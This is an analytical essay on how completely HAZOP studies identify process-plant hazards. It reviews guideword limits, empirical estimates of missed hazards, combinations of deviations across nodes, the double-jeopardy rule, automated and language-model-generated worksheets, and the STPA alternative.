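Baybutt, who has written on hazard analysis for Primatech, criticised HAZOP in a 2015 article, *A critique of the Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) study*. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarises his criticisms as twelve weaknesses. The overall conclusion is that HAZOP may in theory be able to identify hazards thoroughly but is unlikely to do so in practice. One of the twelve weaknesses is "limitations of guide words", and several others concern what the words can and can't prompt.

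One of these is the treatment of multiple, compound and repeated deviations. A guideword names one departure at a time. Water in line A might be harmless at the normal temperature, and a high temperature might be harmless when A is pure, but the two together could produce a dangerous pressure. AS WELL AS material and MORE temperature are separate cells, so a team could correctly dismiss each one on its own. A node with 35 cells has 35 × 34 ÷ 2 = 595 pairs, before removing contradictory ones such as NO flow with MORE flow. Examining all 595 at the pace that Primatech's estimates imply for single cells would take between 34 and 68 hours. The surging hose is an example of a repeated deviation, where each departure may be tolerable but the repetition causes harm.

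The summary also mentions that it is difficult to identify the important deviations and to focus on a specific type of hazard. The guidewords don't refer to fire, poisoning or explosion, so a team worried about one of these has to work through the grid to find it. Another weakness is the "deceptive sense of security" that comes from the method's apparent structure. The broad reading of OTHER THAN can create this sense, because it lets a team say truthfully that its list leaves nothing out.

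### Guidewords as prompts

Defenders of the method can reply that guidewords were never meant to be a proof of coverage. The IEC standard supports this by calling the deviations "triggering devices" for the team, and Primatech warns against picking them from a standard set by rote. On this view, a gap in the list matters little if the team's discussion goes beyond it.

Crawley describes two cases in which a guideword helped a team find a problem. In one, a 1984 HAZOP of drilling operations on the Clyde oil platform examined the diverter, a device that vents high-pressure gas from shallow rock. Using AS WELL AS, the team found that the proposed two-way design was unreliable and would erode at the bends. The platform adopted a single diverter instead, which Crawley says was the first in the world.

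The other case is an accident investigation. One of two linked water tanks on an offshore platform had collapsed, and the investigators had considered a sequence of overfilling and siphoning but kept finding reasons to reject it. They then ran a HAZOP on the drawings. It was inconclusive until, at one guideword, a team member slowly worked out that the slope of the vent line could trap water at its end. The water would seal the line, allowing a vacuum to form and crush the tank. The seal was visible on the drawings but not obvious. However, the investigators already knew that a tank had collapsed and were looking for the reason, and Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP would probably not have found the seal.

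Both stories support the claim that guidewords can provoke ideas. They don't support the third premise, because excellent prompts can still miss whole classes of deviation. Primatech defends the words both as prompts and as an exhaustive list, but these claims need different evidence. A few definitions and some logic can support exhaustiveness. How well the words work as prompts is an empirical question, most naturally tested by comparing people who use them with people who have no guidewords.

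De Jong recommends using both unguided brainstorming and the function-based method, because they find different subsets of the hazards, and doing the brainstorming first. In these sessions, air traffic controllers and pilots name anything that might reduce safety. The two basic rules are to produce as many hazards as possible and to allow no criticism or analysis during the session. De Jong reports that the sessions often yield hazards the function-based method would not easily find, such as controllers relying too heavily on an alerting system that works well. By contrast, the 2016 HAZOP standard puts its open question, the "common sense check", at the end, after the team has spent hours thinking in terms of guidewords.

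De Jong's advice rests mainly on the laboratory's experience and Crawley's on his own, and neither gives a measured comparison. Testing the guidewords would need several teams with similar expertise to study the same plant for the same number of hours, some using all seven words, some using all but OTHER THAN, and some brainstorming freely. The researchers would score each team against hazards that came to light when similar plants operated, since a list drawn up by one of the teams would favour that team's method. If the teams without OTHER THAN found just as many hazards, the word would add very little to the search, even if it adds to the logic of the coverage argument.

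## How many hazards do completed HAZOP studies miss?

A HAZOP worksheet doesn't list the hazards the team missed, so nobody can count them from it. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, reduces the problem to whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. He argues that analysts can't answer these questions with HAZOP. To estimate the number of misses, a researcher needs a list of hazards that the study team didn't write. The researcher can wait for incidents and check whether the study predicted them, or have experts draw up a reference list for the same plant. The researcher can also have a second team study the plant separately, and estimate from the overlap how many hazards both teams missed.

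Published figures for the share of hazards that HAZOP studies find range from about a quarter to nearly 90%. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in how researchers defined a hazard and which lists of hazards they treated as complete, though the plants and teams also differed.

### Looking back from incidents

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that when researchers check incidents against earlier analyses, they commonly find that the analyses had identified only half of the important scenarios, where a scenario is a cause and the events that follow from it. Suokas got a better result for HAZOP when he tested several hazard identification techniques. According to Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, he measured HAZOP's "validity" at 71%, meaning that it found 71% of the hazards that appeared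 in accident reports. He measured its "coverage" at 89%, but coverage leaves out hazards of kinds that the method doesn't look for.

Incidents are a biased sample of hazards. If a team finds a hazard and the designers remove it, that hazard causes no incident, so a review of incidents leaves it out. Suppose a plant starts with 100 hazards, the HAZOP team finds 90 of them, and the company eliminates 80 of those. Twenty remain, ten that the team found and ten that it missed. If incidents arise from these twenty at random, investigators will conclude that the study predicted only about half of the incidents, although it found 90% of the original hazards.

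The bias can also favour the study, because the worst accidents are rare and a hazard that everyone missed may cause nothing for decades. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues argued in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that fifteen or so years of satisfactory operation would not be enough evidence that a platform doesn't need a HAZOP. An automatic shutdown system, for example, can be much less reliable than it needs to be and still not fail in that time.

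Some figures also count failures other than missed hazards. *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator for HAZOP Study* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 dissertation by Alshethry in which incomplete scenarios contributed to 52.5% of incidents. That figure includes incidents at plants that had done no hazard analysis, so it isn't a miss rate for completed studies.

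An accident can follow even from a hazard that the team found. Baybutt (2003) notes in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* that the team still has to think the scenario serious enough for a recommendation, managers have to agree, and someone has to do the work. Even then, the new safeguard can fail.

### Eight teams and one drawing

Comparing a HAZOP study with a reference list of hazards can show what the study missed without waiting for accidents. Mukharror and colleagues gave eight HAZOP teams the same drawing of a three-phase separator, a vessel that splits the fluid from a well into gas, condensate (a light oil) and water. The team leaders had 4 to 19 years of experience. Separately, three process safety experts agreed on a list of 54 scenarios for that drawing. They started from the American Petroleum Institute's checklist for pressure vessels on offshore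 platforms and dropped the entries that did not apply.

The best team found 19 of the 54 scenarios, the worst found 13, and the average was 29.2%. All eight teams recorded that a blocked outlet could cause too much pressure, which is the best-known danger of such a vessel. But 8 of the 18 kinds of scenario on the list appeared in no team's records. These included corrosion, erosion, liquid expanding as it warms in a closed pipe, and both temperature scenarios. Temperature is one of the usual parameters in a process plant, but the paper's examples of the deviations that teams defined cover only flow, pressure and level, so some teams may have had no temperature cells to examine.

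The average probably understates what the teams knew. The experts' list includes a closed valve on the discharge side of the water pump four times, as a cause of excess pressure in the separator, damage at the pump, liquid reaching the compressor, and corrosion. A team that recorded only the most serious result would earn one point out of four. The researchers gave credit only for scenarios written out in full, so a team that discussed a hazard but recorded it briefly also lost points. These scoring rules explain the low scores better than they explain why none of the eight teams recorded certain kinds of scenario.

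Teams with more experienced leaders tended to score higher. Leader experience accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores (R² = 0.676), although with only eight teams, one unusual team could change that figure considerably. In one of Suokas's cases, however, the most experienced practitioner identified the fewest hazards.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging and releasing one catch, then counting the tagged fish in a second. The same calculation works for hazards. Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams found 50 different hazards between them, so by this estimate they both missed about 10.

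| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A found it | 20 | 20 |
| Team A missed it | 10 | Unknown |

Team B found 20 of team A's 40 hazards, which is half. If team B was equally good at finding the hazards that team A missed, it found half of those too. It found 10, so there must be 20, and the other 10 escaped both teams. The estimated total is 60, of which the teams found 50 between them. In general, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers that each team found and N₁₂ is the number in common,

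total = N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂ = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

and

missed by both = (N₁ − N₁₂) × (N₂ − N₁₂) ÷ N₁₂ = 20 × 10 ÷ 20 = 10

The calculation assumes that the two teams find hazards independently, meaning that a hazard found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. This fails if some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, 40 obvious and 60 obscure, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 42 hazards, with 33 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 53. Together the teams find 51, so they would conclude that they had missed two or three hazards when they had actually missed 49.

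Hazards that neither team could have recognised don't affect the estimate, so it can be too low. In the separator study, any two teams would both have listed the blocked outlet and missed the expanding liquid. The estimate can also be too high if the teams' lists barely overlap, as may happen when one team consists of chemists and the other of electrical engineers.

Caseley and colleagues tried the method on a Ministry of Defence project in which two contractors competed to supply the same equipment. Both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. A safety auditor compared their lists of hazards halfway through this stage of the project. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them again at the end.

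| Comparison | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found by either | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 | 19.6 |
| Halfway, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 | 11.5 |
| At the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 | 0.9 |

By the end, each contractor had found about 85% to 88% of the estimated total, and together they had apparently missed less than one hazard. The last number is doubtful because the contractors had so much in common. They worked from the same statement of requirements, under the same safety standard, with similarly qualified staff and almost the same effort (344 and 350 hours on three related tasks). Caseley and colleagues say that these similarities add to confidence in the results. The similarities do make the comparison between contractors fairer, but they also make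 it more likely that both overlooked the same hazards.

Matching the lists also took judgement. One contractor listed "human error" where the other listed inadequate training, a stressful working environment and inadequate technical publications. Some mismatches reflected different designs, but others looked like omissions. For example, only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

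The contractors agreed on the severity of 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. For two of the others, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the disagreements, such as one design using more toxic materials.

Suokas used a simpler measure, which he called reliability. He divided the number of hazards one team found by the number all the teams in the experiment found between them. Reliability for HAZOP reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when he also counted deviations and standing conditions that contribute to accidents. Hazards that every team missed don't enter this calculation either.

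### One distillation unit, checked four times

Taylor tested completeness at Risø by following a chemical plant through construction and operation. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes such a project in detail. The unit, at Grindsted Products, separated methanol from a urethane product in batches. The team aimed for a design in which no single equipment failure or operating error could release liquid or overpressure a vessel.

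The study began with a HAZOP of a plant with seven sections. A team of four spent one day on them and made 12 modifications to the design, about half of which the designers would have made later anyway. According to the paper, this version of HAZOP should in principle give a complete analysis of all disturbances in the plant.

Three people then spent three days asking, for each of the 15 steps of the operating procedure, what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object, and so on. This "action error analysis" led to 23 more modifications, two of which are marked as deleted in the report's list. A third check used a list of ways accidents happen, compiled from about 2,000 case histories. It took 20 minutes and revealed one more hazard. The fourth check was the commissioning of the plant in November 1980.

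Taylor and colleagues examined why the HAZOP missed the problems that the action error analysis found. The team did not have the operating procedures, so it did not consider a valve that stayed open from the previous step. The HAZOP also stopped at the unit's boundary, while the later analysis followed consequences beyond it and found that a storage tank needed protection against a vacuum. Each step of a batch process also has its own normal state, so a team has to go through the procedure to identify deviations.

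Commissioning revealed 20 problems, many of them routine, such as leaking flanges. The most serious was that a single fault in the electronic controller could open the bottom valve of the heated vessel at any time and release boiling methanol, which violated the team's safety criterion. According to the record, the team had already identified the general problem and ordered some changes, but the action sheet was ambiguous and nobody finished the fix. An auditor counting identified hazards would still have marked this one as found.

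The team had also considered that product might freeze in the condenser and block it, but did not think this was serious. In operation, the condenser blocked more often than expected, partly because the warm water supply was sometimes cooler than the team had assumed.

None of these numbers converts directly into a percentage of hazards missed, because they count modifications and problems of very different importance. Mukharror and colleagues attribute to the Risø report a finding that HAZOP identified 22% of scenarios, but don't explain how it was calculated. Taylor and colleagues distinguish two meanings of completeness: the proportion of risk sources found, and the proportion of the expected loss that comes from the sources found. A study that missed 10 of 60 hazards would be 83% complete in the first sense, but if one of the ten could destroy the plant, it might be far less complete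 in the second.

The project also included a small comparison of two HAZOPs, one of an earlier design and one of the final design. For the vessels in both designs, the earlier study recorded 9 disturbances and led to 2 modifications. The later study, which used worksheets with common causes already printed on them, recorded 19 disturbances and led to 12 modifications. The later team could build on the earlier results, so the printed lists can't explain all of the increase. Taylor and colleagues thought the lists were most useful near the end of a long session, when patience and imagination were running low.

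### Bad method or bad practice?

Better management should fix misses caused by poorly conducted studies, but those that come from the method itself would remain. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) summarises a later article in which Baybutt divides the causes of missed hazards into technical constraints, human behaviour during sessions, and poor quality control.

Some of the ten reasons that Baybutt's 2003 paper gives for missed hazards apply even to a capable team with accurate drawings and plenty of time. Nobody can list a failure mechanism that science has not yet discovered. Accidents that require several events are also hard to identify, especially if the events begin in different nodes. Teams judge likelihood without calculations, so they tend to dismiss long sequences as not credible. Engineers design plants so that a major fire or explosion requires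 several failures, which means the worst accidents are often the ones a team is most likely to dismiss.

Other causes come from how companies run their studies. Two common ones, according to Feltoe, are the lack of a design review before the HAZOP and too little time for the study. Without a review, the team ends up discussing whether the design works at all instead of looking for ways it could fail. Time runs short because managers often fix the number of days before anyone has counted the nodes. In New Zealand's dairy industry, the start of the milk season in September sets the deadline.

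Rushton and colleagues found that HAZOP practice varied widely among ten offshore oil and gas operators. A large majority had adapted the Chemical Industries Association's guidelines in their own ways. Some let the person running a project decide whether a modification needed a HAZOP. Start-up, shutdown and maintenance received uneven attention, although they are likely to be more dangerous than normal running. Some companies recorded only the items that led to an action.

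Fatigue is harder to classify, because a company can shorten the sessions but the repetition comes from the guideword grid. Rushton and colleagues point out that meeting the same scenario under several guidewords makes the work tedious, so people propose fewer causes. Cameron and colleagues also list repetitiveness and the limits of human imagination among the challenges of using HAZOP. Baybutt notes that after a team discovers a serious hazard and discusses it at length, it may feel that it has done its job for that part of the plant and move on too soon.

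Baybutt still defends the method. He compares a team that missed an accident to a doctor who loses a patient despite responsible care, and thinks it unfair to blame either without evidence of poor work. He adds that even an unlikely accident can happen tomorrow, so its occurrence doesn't show that the study should have identified it. He considers process hazard analysis the best available tool for finding potential accidents, but writes that no method can identify all accidents.

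Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that repeated HAZOPs of the same unit at ExxonMobil's Fawley refinery and petrochemical site in England found substantially fewer medium and higher risks each time. In 2017 and 2018, investigators of potentially serious incidents linked only two root causes to the site's system for assessing and managing risk. This suggests that careful, repeated studies leave few ordinary hazards undiscovered. But the counts would also fall if the remaining hazards were ones that the method tends to miss.

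Kenny also describes a team that found more by using other evidence. Instead of doing a full HAZOP, the team reviewed alarm records and what had changed in a unit since the last study. Several tall towers at the site could overflow during start-up, the kind of event that led to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Earlier studies had identified this hazard and rated its risk low. Since that assessment, one tower's high-level alarm had gone off 14 times, many of them because steam supply interruptions had made restarts more common. The team concluded that the risk had increased about tenfold and rated it medium for all eight towers.

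### Worksheets filled in by language models

Engineers have tried to automate HAZOP for decades. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) draws on more than 30 years of experience and several full-scale validation studies to conclude that automated techniques significantly improve a study's quality when combined with manual work, and save a limited amount of time. Cameron and colleagues were less satisfied with the attempts at partial automation they reviewed.

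Language models can produce plausible entries for any number of cells, so they provide an unusually direct test of whether a full worksheet means that someone has found the hazards. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model) the same plant drawing and standardised instructions. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long without human help, and the researchers compared these with one that experts had prepared.

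All four models scored above 86% on similarity to the experts' worksheet, measured by F1. This score combines how much of the generated material matches the reference with how much of the reference it reproduces. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, depending on the model. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedural, such as instructions to operators.

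A model's entry can easily be worded much like the correct one and still be wrong. Suppose the correct entry is that a closed outlet valve raises the pressure in a vessel. If the model wrote "lowers" instead of "raises", nearly every word would match, but an engineer who relied on the entry would look for the wrong hazard.

Validity is closer to discrimination than to completeness. Taylor and colleagues use "discrimination" for the proportion of suspected risk sources that turn out to be real. A worksheet full of invalid scenarios might still include every real hazard, although someone would have to sort through it to find them. The experiment shows that filled cells are poor evidence of sound analysis, but it doesn't measure how many hazards the models missed. GPT-4o is several generations old, so newer models may well do better.

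Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried to improve a language model's results by breaking the task into steps, giving worked examples and prompting the model to reason before answering. They tested it on a transportable water production system, and experts on the system reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the model as an aid to the early stages of a study and advise caution about its use. Expert review is better suited to checking accuracy than coverage, because a reviewer can reject a wrong scenario after reading it but has to think of a missing one to notice that it is missing.

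## Which hazards are missed when nodes are examined one at a time?

Two deviations that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A team that studies one node at a time is especially likely to miss such a combination when the deviations occur at different nodes. BSI's two-reactant plant is simple enough to show this with numbers.

### Two small changes

Suppose the designer sets the flow of A at 1.10 units and the flow of B at 1.00. The danger begins when the ratio A/B falls below 1.

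| Condition | Flow of A | Flow of B | A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| A falls by 6% | 1.034 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| B rises by 6% | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Both | 1.034 | 1.06 | 0.98 |

If only one variable departs from its design value, A has to fall by more than 9%, or B rise by more than 10%, before the reactor is in danger. If A falls and B rises together, about 5% each is enough.

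A competent team can examine both lines and miss this. At line A, it applies LESS to the transfer and asks for the trip in BSI's worksheet, which stops pump B when the flow of A is too low. B should flow at 1.00, so the team sets the trip at 1.02, which seems to leave a margin. At line B, it applies MORE and, by the same reasoning, sets a high-flow trip at 1.08. Each setting is sensible for its own line, but if A flows at 1.034 and B at 1.06, neither trip acts and the reactor has too much B.

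The team could have spotted the hazard from the written intent, because line A is meant to flow faster than line B and a fast pump on line B departs from that intent. But the causes that IEC (2001) lists for NO transfer and LESS transfer are all on line A's side. Although the sample worksheet isn't exhaustive, it shows how easily people examining line A look for causes only there.

Making the flow ratio A/B a parameter of the reactor fixes the problem. The study then examines LESS ratio, which can be caused by a low flow of A, a high flow of B, or both. The natural safeguard is a trip that compares the two flows and stops pump B when the ratio drops below, say, 1.02. Neither 6% change alone would trigger it, but the two together would.

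The team has to know that this ratio matters, and in this case it knows because somebody understood the chemistry. But ten nodes with one flow each have 45 possible ratios, not counting comparisons such as a temperature at one node with a composition at another, and the guidewords don't help the team choose which to examine.

### Counting the pairs

A study with 10 nodes and 35 cells at each has 350 cells. The number of pairs of deviations at different nodes is the number of pairs of nodes times the number of ways to take one cell from each:

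(10 × 9 ÷ 2) × 35² = 45 × 1,225 = 55,125

That is 157.5 times the original 350. Since the 350 cells take 20 to 40 hours at the pace Primatech suggests, the pairs would take 3,150 to 6,300 hours. Primatech also puts a typical session at three to six hours, so a team meeting six hours a day would need 525 to 1,050 days. There are more than five million combinations of three deviations at three different nodes.

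Most of these pairs are impossible or harmless, and a team could skip pairs of nodes that can't affect each other. Even if each node affected only the next one in line, the nine remaining pairs of nodes would give 11,025 pairs of deviations. In real plants, shared power, cooling water and vent systems also connect nodes that are far apart on the drawing, so the team could skip fewer pairs.

The count also omits the size of each deviation. LESS transfer at line A with MORE transfer at line B counts as one pair. A team that imagined two large changes would correctly call the combination explosive but wouldn't learn that a 5% change in each is enough.

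### What teams already do about it

The clause on limitations in the standard's 2001 edition (5.3) describes HAZOP as a technique that "considers system parts individually". It adds that a serious hazard sometimes involves an interaction between several parts, and that analysts may then need to study the hazard with event trees or fault trees.

Teams are also supposed to follow each deviation beyond the node where they found it. The same clause warns that many accidents have happened because a small local modification had effects elsewhere. It says that carrying the implications of a deviation from one part to the next would overcome this, but that "in practice this is frequently not done". IEC replaced that statement in 2016. As Primatech quotes the new text, causes and consequences "have to be followed across the system". The text also cautions that in a highly interlinked system the team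 might not follow every eventuality. The new edition has the team re-examine a finished node if a change elsewhere makes that necessary, and suggests that the team consider the whole system after finishing a node.

Tracing works well for a disturbance that starts in one place and spreads through the pipes, but less well for one that spreads by other routes. Baybutt (2015), in *The treatment of domino effects in process hazard analysis*, writes that chains of escalating events, which can run through a process and beyond it, have received less attention in hazard analysis than in accident surveys and risk calculations. Tracing also misses the ratio hazard unless someone traces two deviations together. A team that follows only a 6% fall in A to the reactor finds a ratio of 1.03 and sees no hazard.

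A global node gives the team a place to discuss such combinations. Primatech says one purpose of a global node is to find scenarios that a focus on individual nodes may hide, such as multiple failures with causes in more than one node. But the team still has to think of the combinations, since a global node doesn't come with a list of them.

Larger nodes also help, because whoever writes the intent for a node containing line A, line B and the reactor has to state how the two flows relate. Merging ten nodes in pairs to make five cuts the number of cross-node pairs from 55,125 to 12,250, assuming 35 cells at each node. But the team still has to find the interactions inside each merged node using one guideword at a time, which is part of why Primatech expects large nodes to complicate the analysis.

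Fault trees deal with combinations directly. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as "A/B below 1", and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the events that could produce it. For this reactor, the tree would have three branches under an OR gate: A more than 9% low, B more than 10% high, or an AND gate combining A about 5% low with B about 5% high. An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safeguard. In 2001 the IEC suggested that analysts use HAZOP for single deviations and then a fault tree for several at once.

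This division of labour depends on HAZOP finding the event at the top of the tree. It does so here because a large enough fall in A causes an explosion by itself. But suppose a reactor can tolerate either too much catalyst or a failed agitator, and runs out of control only when both happen. A runaway reaction would appear in neither cell, so the analysts would have no reason to build the tree. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, uses this same combination as its example and admits that HAZOP "is not great at finding these".

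### The double-jeopardy rule

Many teams have a rule against discussing such combinations, which practitioners call "double jeopardy". Process Improvement Institute defines double jeopardy as two independent causes existing at the same time. A cause followed by the failure of a safeguard is not double jeopardy. If a pump stops and the valve that should prevent backflow then sticks open, the team has to consider both, because almost every serious accident requires a safeguard to fail.

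The justification for the rule is that independent failures rarely coincide. If two faults occur r₁ and r₂ times a year and last d₁ and d₂ years each time, the expected number of overlaps per year is roughly

r₁ × r₂ × (d₁ + d₂)

Two independent faults that each happen once in ten years and last a day would overlap about once in 18,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 2/365 per year). Process Improvement Institute gives a similar figure, about one chance in 10,000 per year, for two independent causes that occur at nearly the same time. A team with limited time can reasonably spend it on other hazards.

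If the first fault goes unnoticed and lasts six months instead of a day, the two faults overlap far more often, about once in 200 years. The calculation hardly applies to small drifts. A 6% drop in a pump's output would not count as a failure, and it might persist for weeks. If low flow in A and high flow in B are each present a tenth of the time, independently, they coincide 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

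The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. Process Improvement Institute describes two pumps that feed a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks up heavy oil at high pressure. Losing one pump reduces production, but losing both can send hot material at 1,500 psi back towards a feed tank at 150 psi. Teams normally treat the shared cause, a loss of power, as one event, but they can do this only for shared causes they recognise. Aircraft used to lose several engines on one flight because the same mechanic had made the same mistake on each, until the US aviation regulator required airlines to stagger engine maintenance.

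Fatigue is a shared cause of errors that does not appear on any drawing. Process Improvement Institute estimates that exhausted staff make errors 20 times as often as usual, so when two people are both exhausted, their errors are 20 × 20 = 400 times as likely to coincide. If each error normally happens once in 1,000 start-ups, exhaustion makes both happen together once in 2,500 start-ups instead of once in a million.

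The consultancy's main case is the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia. During one start-up, operators did not fill the residue treater, a vessel for decomposing leftover product, with solvent, and the mixture that then entered it was too concentrated. These two errors had different immediate causes. Staff had also left a temperature interlock bypassed, and the relief valve was too small for the runaway reaction that followed. According to Process Improvement Institute, the valve was too small because the hazard analysis of continuous operation had judged that the two errors would not credibly occur together, and because nobody had done a HAZOP of the start-up procedure. A HAZOP of the procedure might have found the combination, since the two errors occur in nearby steps.

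Teams also apply the rule more broadly than its definition allows. H2tools, a hydrogen safety website, describes a safety coordinator who joined a review at a new workplace and found the team discarding scenarios only because they needed several failures. The facility had done this for years, and no auditor or government inspector had challenged it. The team also assumed that certain safeguards would work, so it recorded milder consequences than the credible worst case. Ruling out the failure of safeguards removes most major accidents from the study. H2tools notes that the Bhopal disaster involved up to seven failures, although some were not independent.

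Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* (process hazard analysis) discusses a more careful defence of the rule. Measures that prevent each single failure also make the combination less likely. Primatech accepts this but gives two replies. First, the failures may share a cause that those measures don't address. If a control engineer enters the wrong set point on the level controllers of two distillation columns, the columns may together send more liquid overhead than the shared equipment can handle, and more reliable controllers would not help. Second, the combination may be much worse than either failure, so safeguards chosen for the milder cases may be inadequate, or there may be no safeguards at all. Baybutt (2013), in *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis*, likewise warns that ignoring multiple failures can lead teams to miss scenarios and underestimate risks.

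*Instrument Reliability of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks* (2016) proposes replacing the rule with fault-tree calculations to decide when a double failure is likely enough to count as credible, and compares seven combinations of a failed control valve and the position of its bypass valve. Process Improvement Institute relies on judgement instead. Its teams discuss any combination that a member raises and finds credible, reasoning that someone who thinks of one has probably seen it happen. But the institute acknowledges in its written rule that "the HAZOP method is not capable of finding all D-J scenarios". An operator that adopts such a rule in effect limits its coverage argument to single causes, and should state that limit in its safety case.

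### Following deviations through a model of the plant

Computers can follow more paths than a tired team can. Pasman and Rogers (2015), in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, survey two decades of attempts to use them this way. Many represent the plant as a directed graph, with variables as points and arrows showing which variables influence which. In a signed graph, each arrow also shows whether the second variable rises or falls when the first rises. For the two-reactant plant, an arrow marked plus would run from the flow of A to the ratio, and one marked minus from the flow of B. Software that starts from "ratio too low" and follows the arrows backwards reaches both a low flow of A and a high flow of B, whichever line the team was studying.

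However, a sign doesn't give the size of an effect. The graph shows that both changes push the reactor towards danger, but not that a 6% change in one is safe while a 6% change in both is not. If A and B rise together, the signs conflict and the graph alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Programs of this kind can also produce many useless results. Pasman and Rogers report that only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios from one such tool, HAZID, were correct and useful, although developers of other tools claim much better results. Nobody has run all the tools on the same plants, so the claims are hard to compare. Trevor Kletz was impressed by one of the early programs but warned that a team member may know about a dangerous condition that the drawing doesn't show.

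Contessotto (2024), in *Towards phenomena-based HAZOP support*, tried the approach on a slightly simplified version of BSI's two-reactant plant. He drew a graph with modules for the pumps, pipes and reactor, using mass and energy balances to decide what influences what. His program traced every path from each process variable to points that represent risks, and he compared the resulting table with BSI's worksheet. He found the automated version more comprehensive and easier to scale up, but concluded that people still have to supply depth, context and validation. The program does the tracing that teams often skip, but each path starts from one deviation, so finding dangerous pairs of deviations would take a further search.

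Blended hazard identification (BLHAZID), which Ian Cameron and colleagues built from HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis, keeps people in charge of the analysis and uses software to link their results. According to Pasman and Rogers, analysts record each finding as a triplet of cause, deviation and impact, and label each item as a component failure or a functional failure. For line A, a triplet might be "worn impeller; flow of A too low; excess of B in the reactor". The impact in one triplet can be the cause in another, so software can chain thousands of triplets into a causal graph and trace an upset back to its possible origins.

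In such a graph, arrows from both lines would lead to the excess of B, so the two causes would appear in one place for the first time. A person still has to ask whether they can act together, and the software can link only the triplets that somebody wrote down.

### Losses with nothing broken

In the ratio example, both pumps might be within the tolerance their manufacturers promised. Nothing has failed, and the fault lies in a specification that allowed both tolerances at once. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that losses from interactions among components "that are all independently working as designed" are growing in number and importance, mainly because of software. A program doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

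Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop when the ethylbenzene reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. Liquid in a separation vessel then rose too high, and an automatic system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. The automatic system had worked as designed, but its action to protect the flare endangered the reactor.

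The case is weaker evidence against HAZOP than it appears. High level, high pressure and no flow to the flare are ordinary deviations, and a team that traced them across nodes could have noticed the conflict. But everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. That had been true of an earlier version of it, and nobody repeated the tests when its composition changed. A team with that belief would probably have dismissed the possibility of a runaway reaction whatever method it used. Leveson herself calls HAZOP "a very powerful hazard analysis method" and distinguishes it from older techniques that consider only failures.

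Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to be prevented and treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts diagram the software, managers and other people who control the process, along with the commands and feedback that pass between them. They then look for unsafe commands and for scenarios that could lead to them. Pasman and Rogers list STPA's own prompts as four questions about each control action: whether the controller provides it, whether it is unsafe, whether it comes at the wrong time or out of order, and whether it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the two-reactant plant, analysts would begin with the constraint that A must exceed B and then ask who or what enforces it. They would therefore consider the relation between the lines from the start, provided that someone knows about it.

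Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and others the most scientific comparison of HAZOP and STPA. It concerned a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had studied the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later occurred, partly because the team had missed the requirement that a seal gas valve close when another unit, the methanator, tripped. An STPA team that knew nothing about it then studied the same design information and anticipated the causes of the fire, with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

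This is good evidence that STPA can find a kind of hazard that a careful HAZOP missed, but weaker evidence that it finds more hazards overall. The researchers compared the methods on a plant where an accident had already exposed a gap in the HAZOP, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that accident. Leveson lists eleven kinds of weakness that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, including interactions between controllers and conflicting commands, but gives no corresponding list for STPA. She also says that most published comparisons have methodological weaknesses and that the process industry needs more comparisons.

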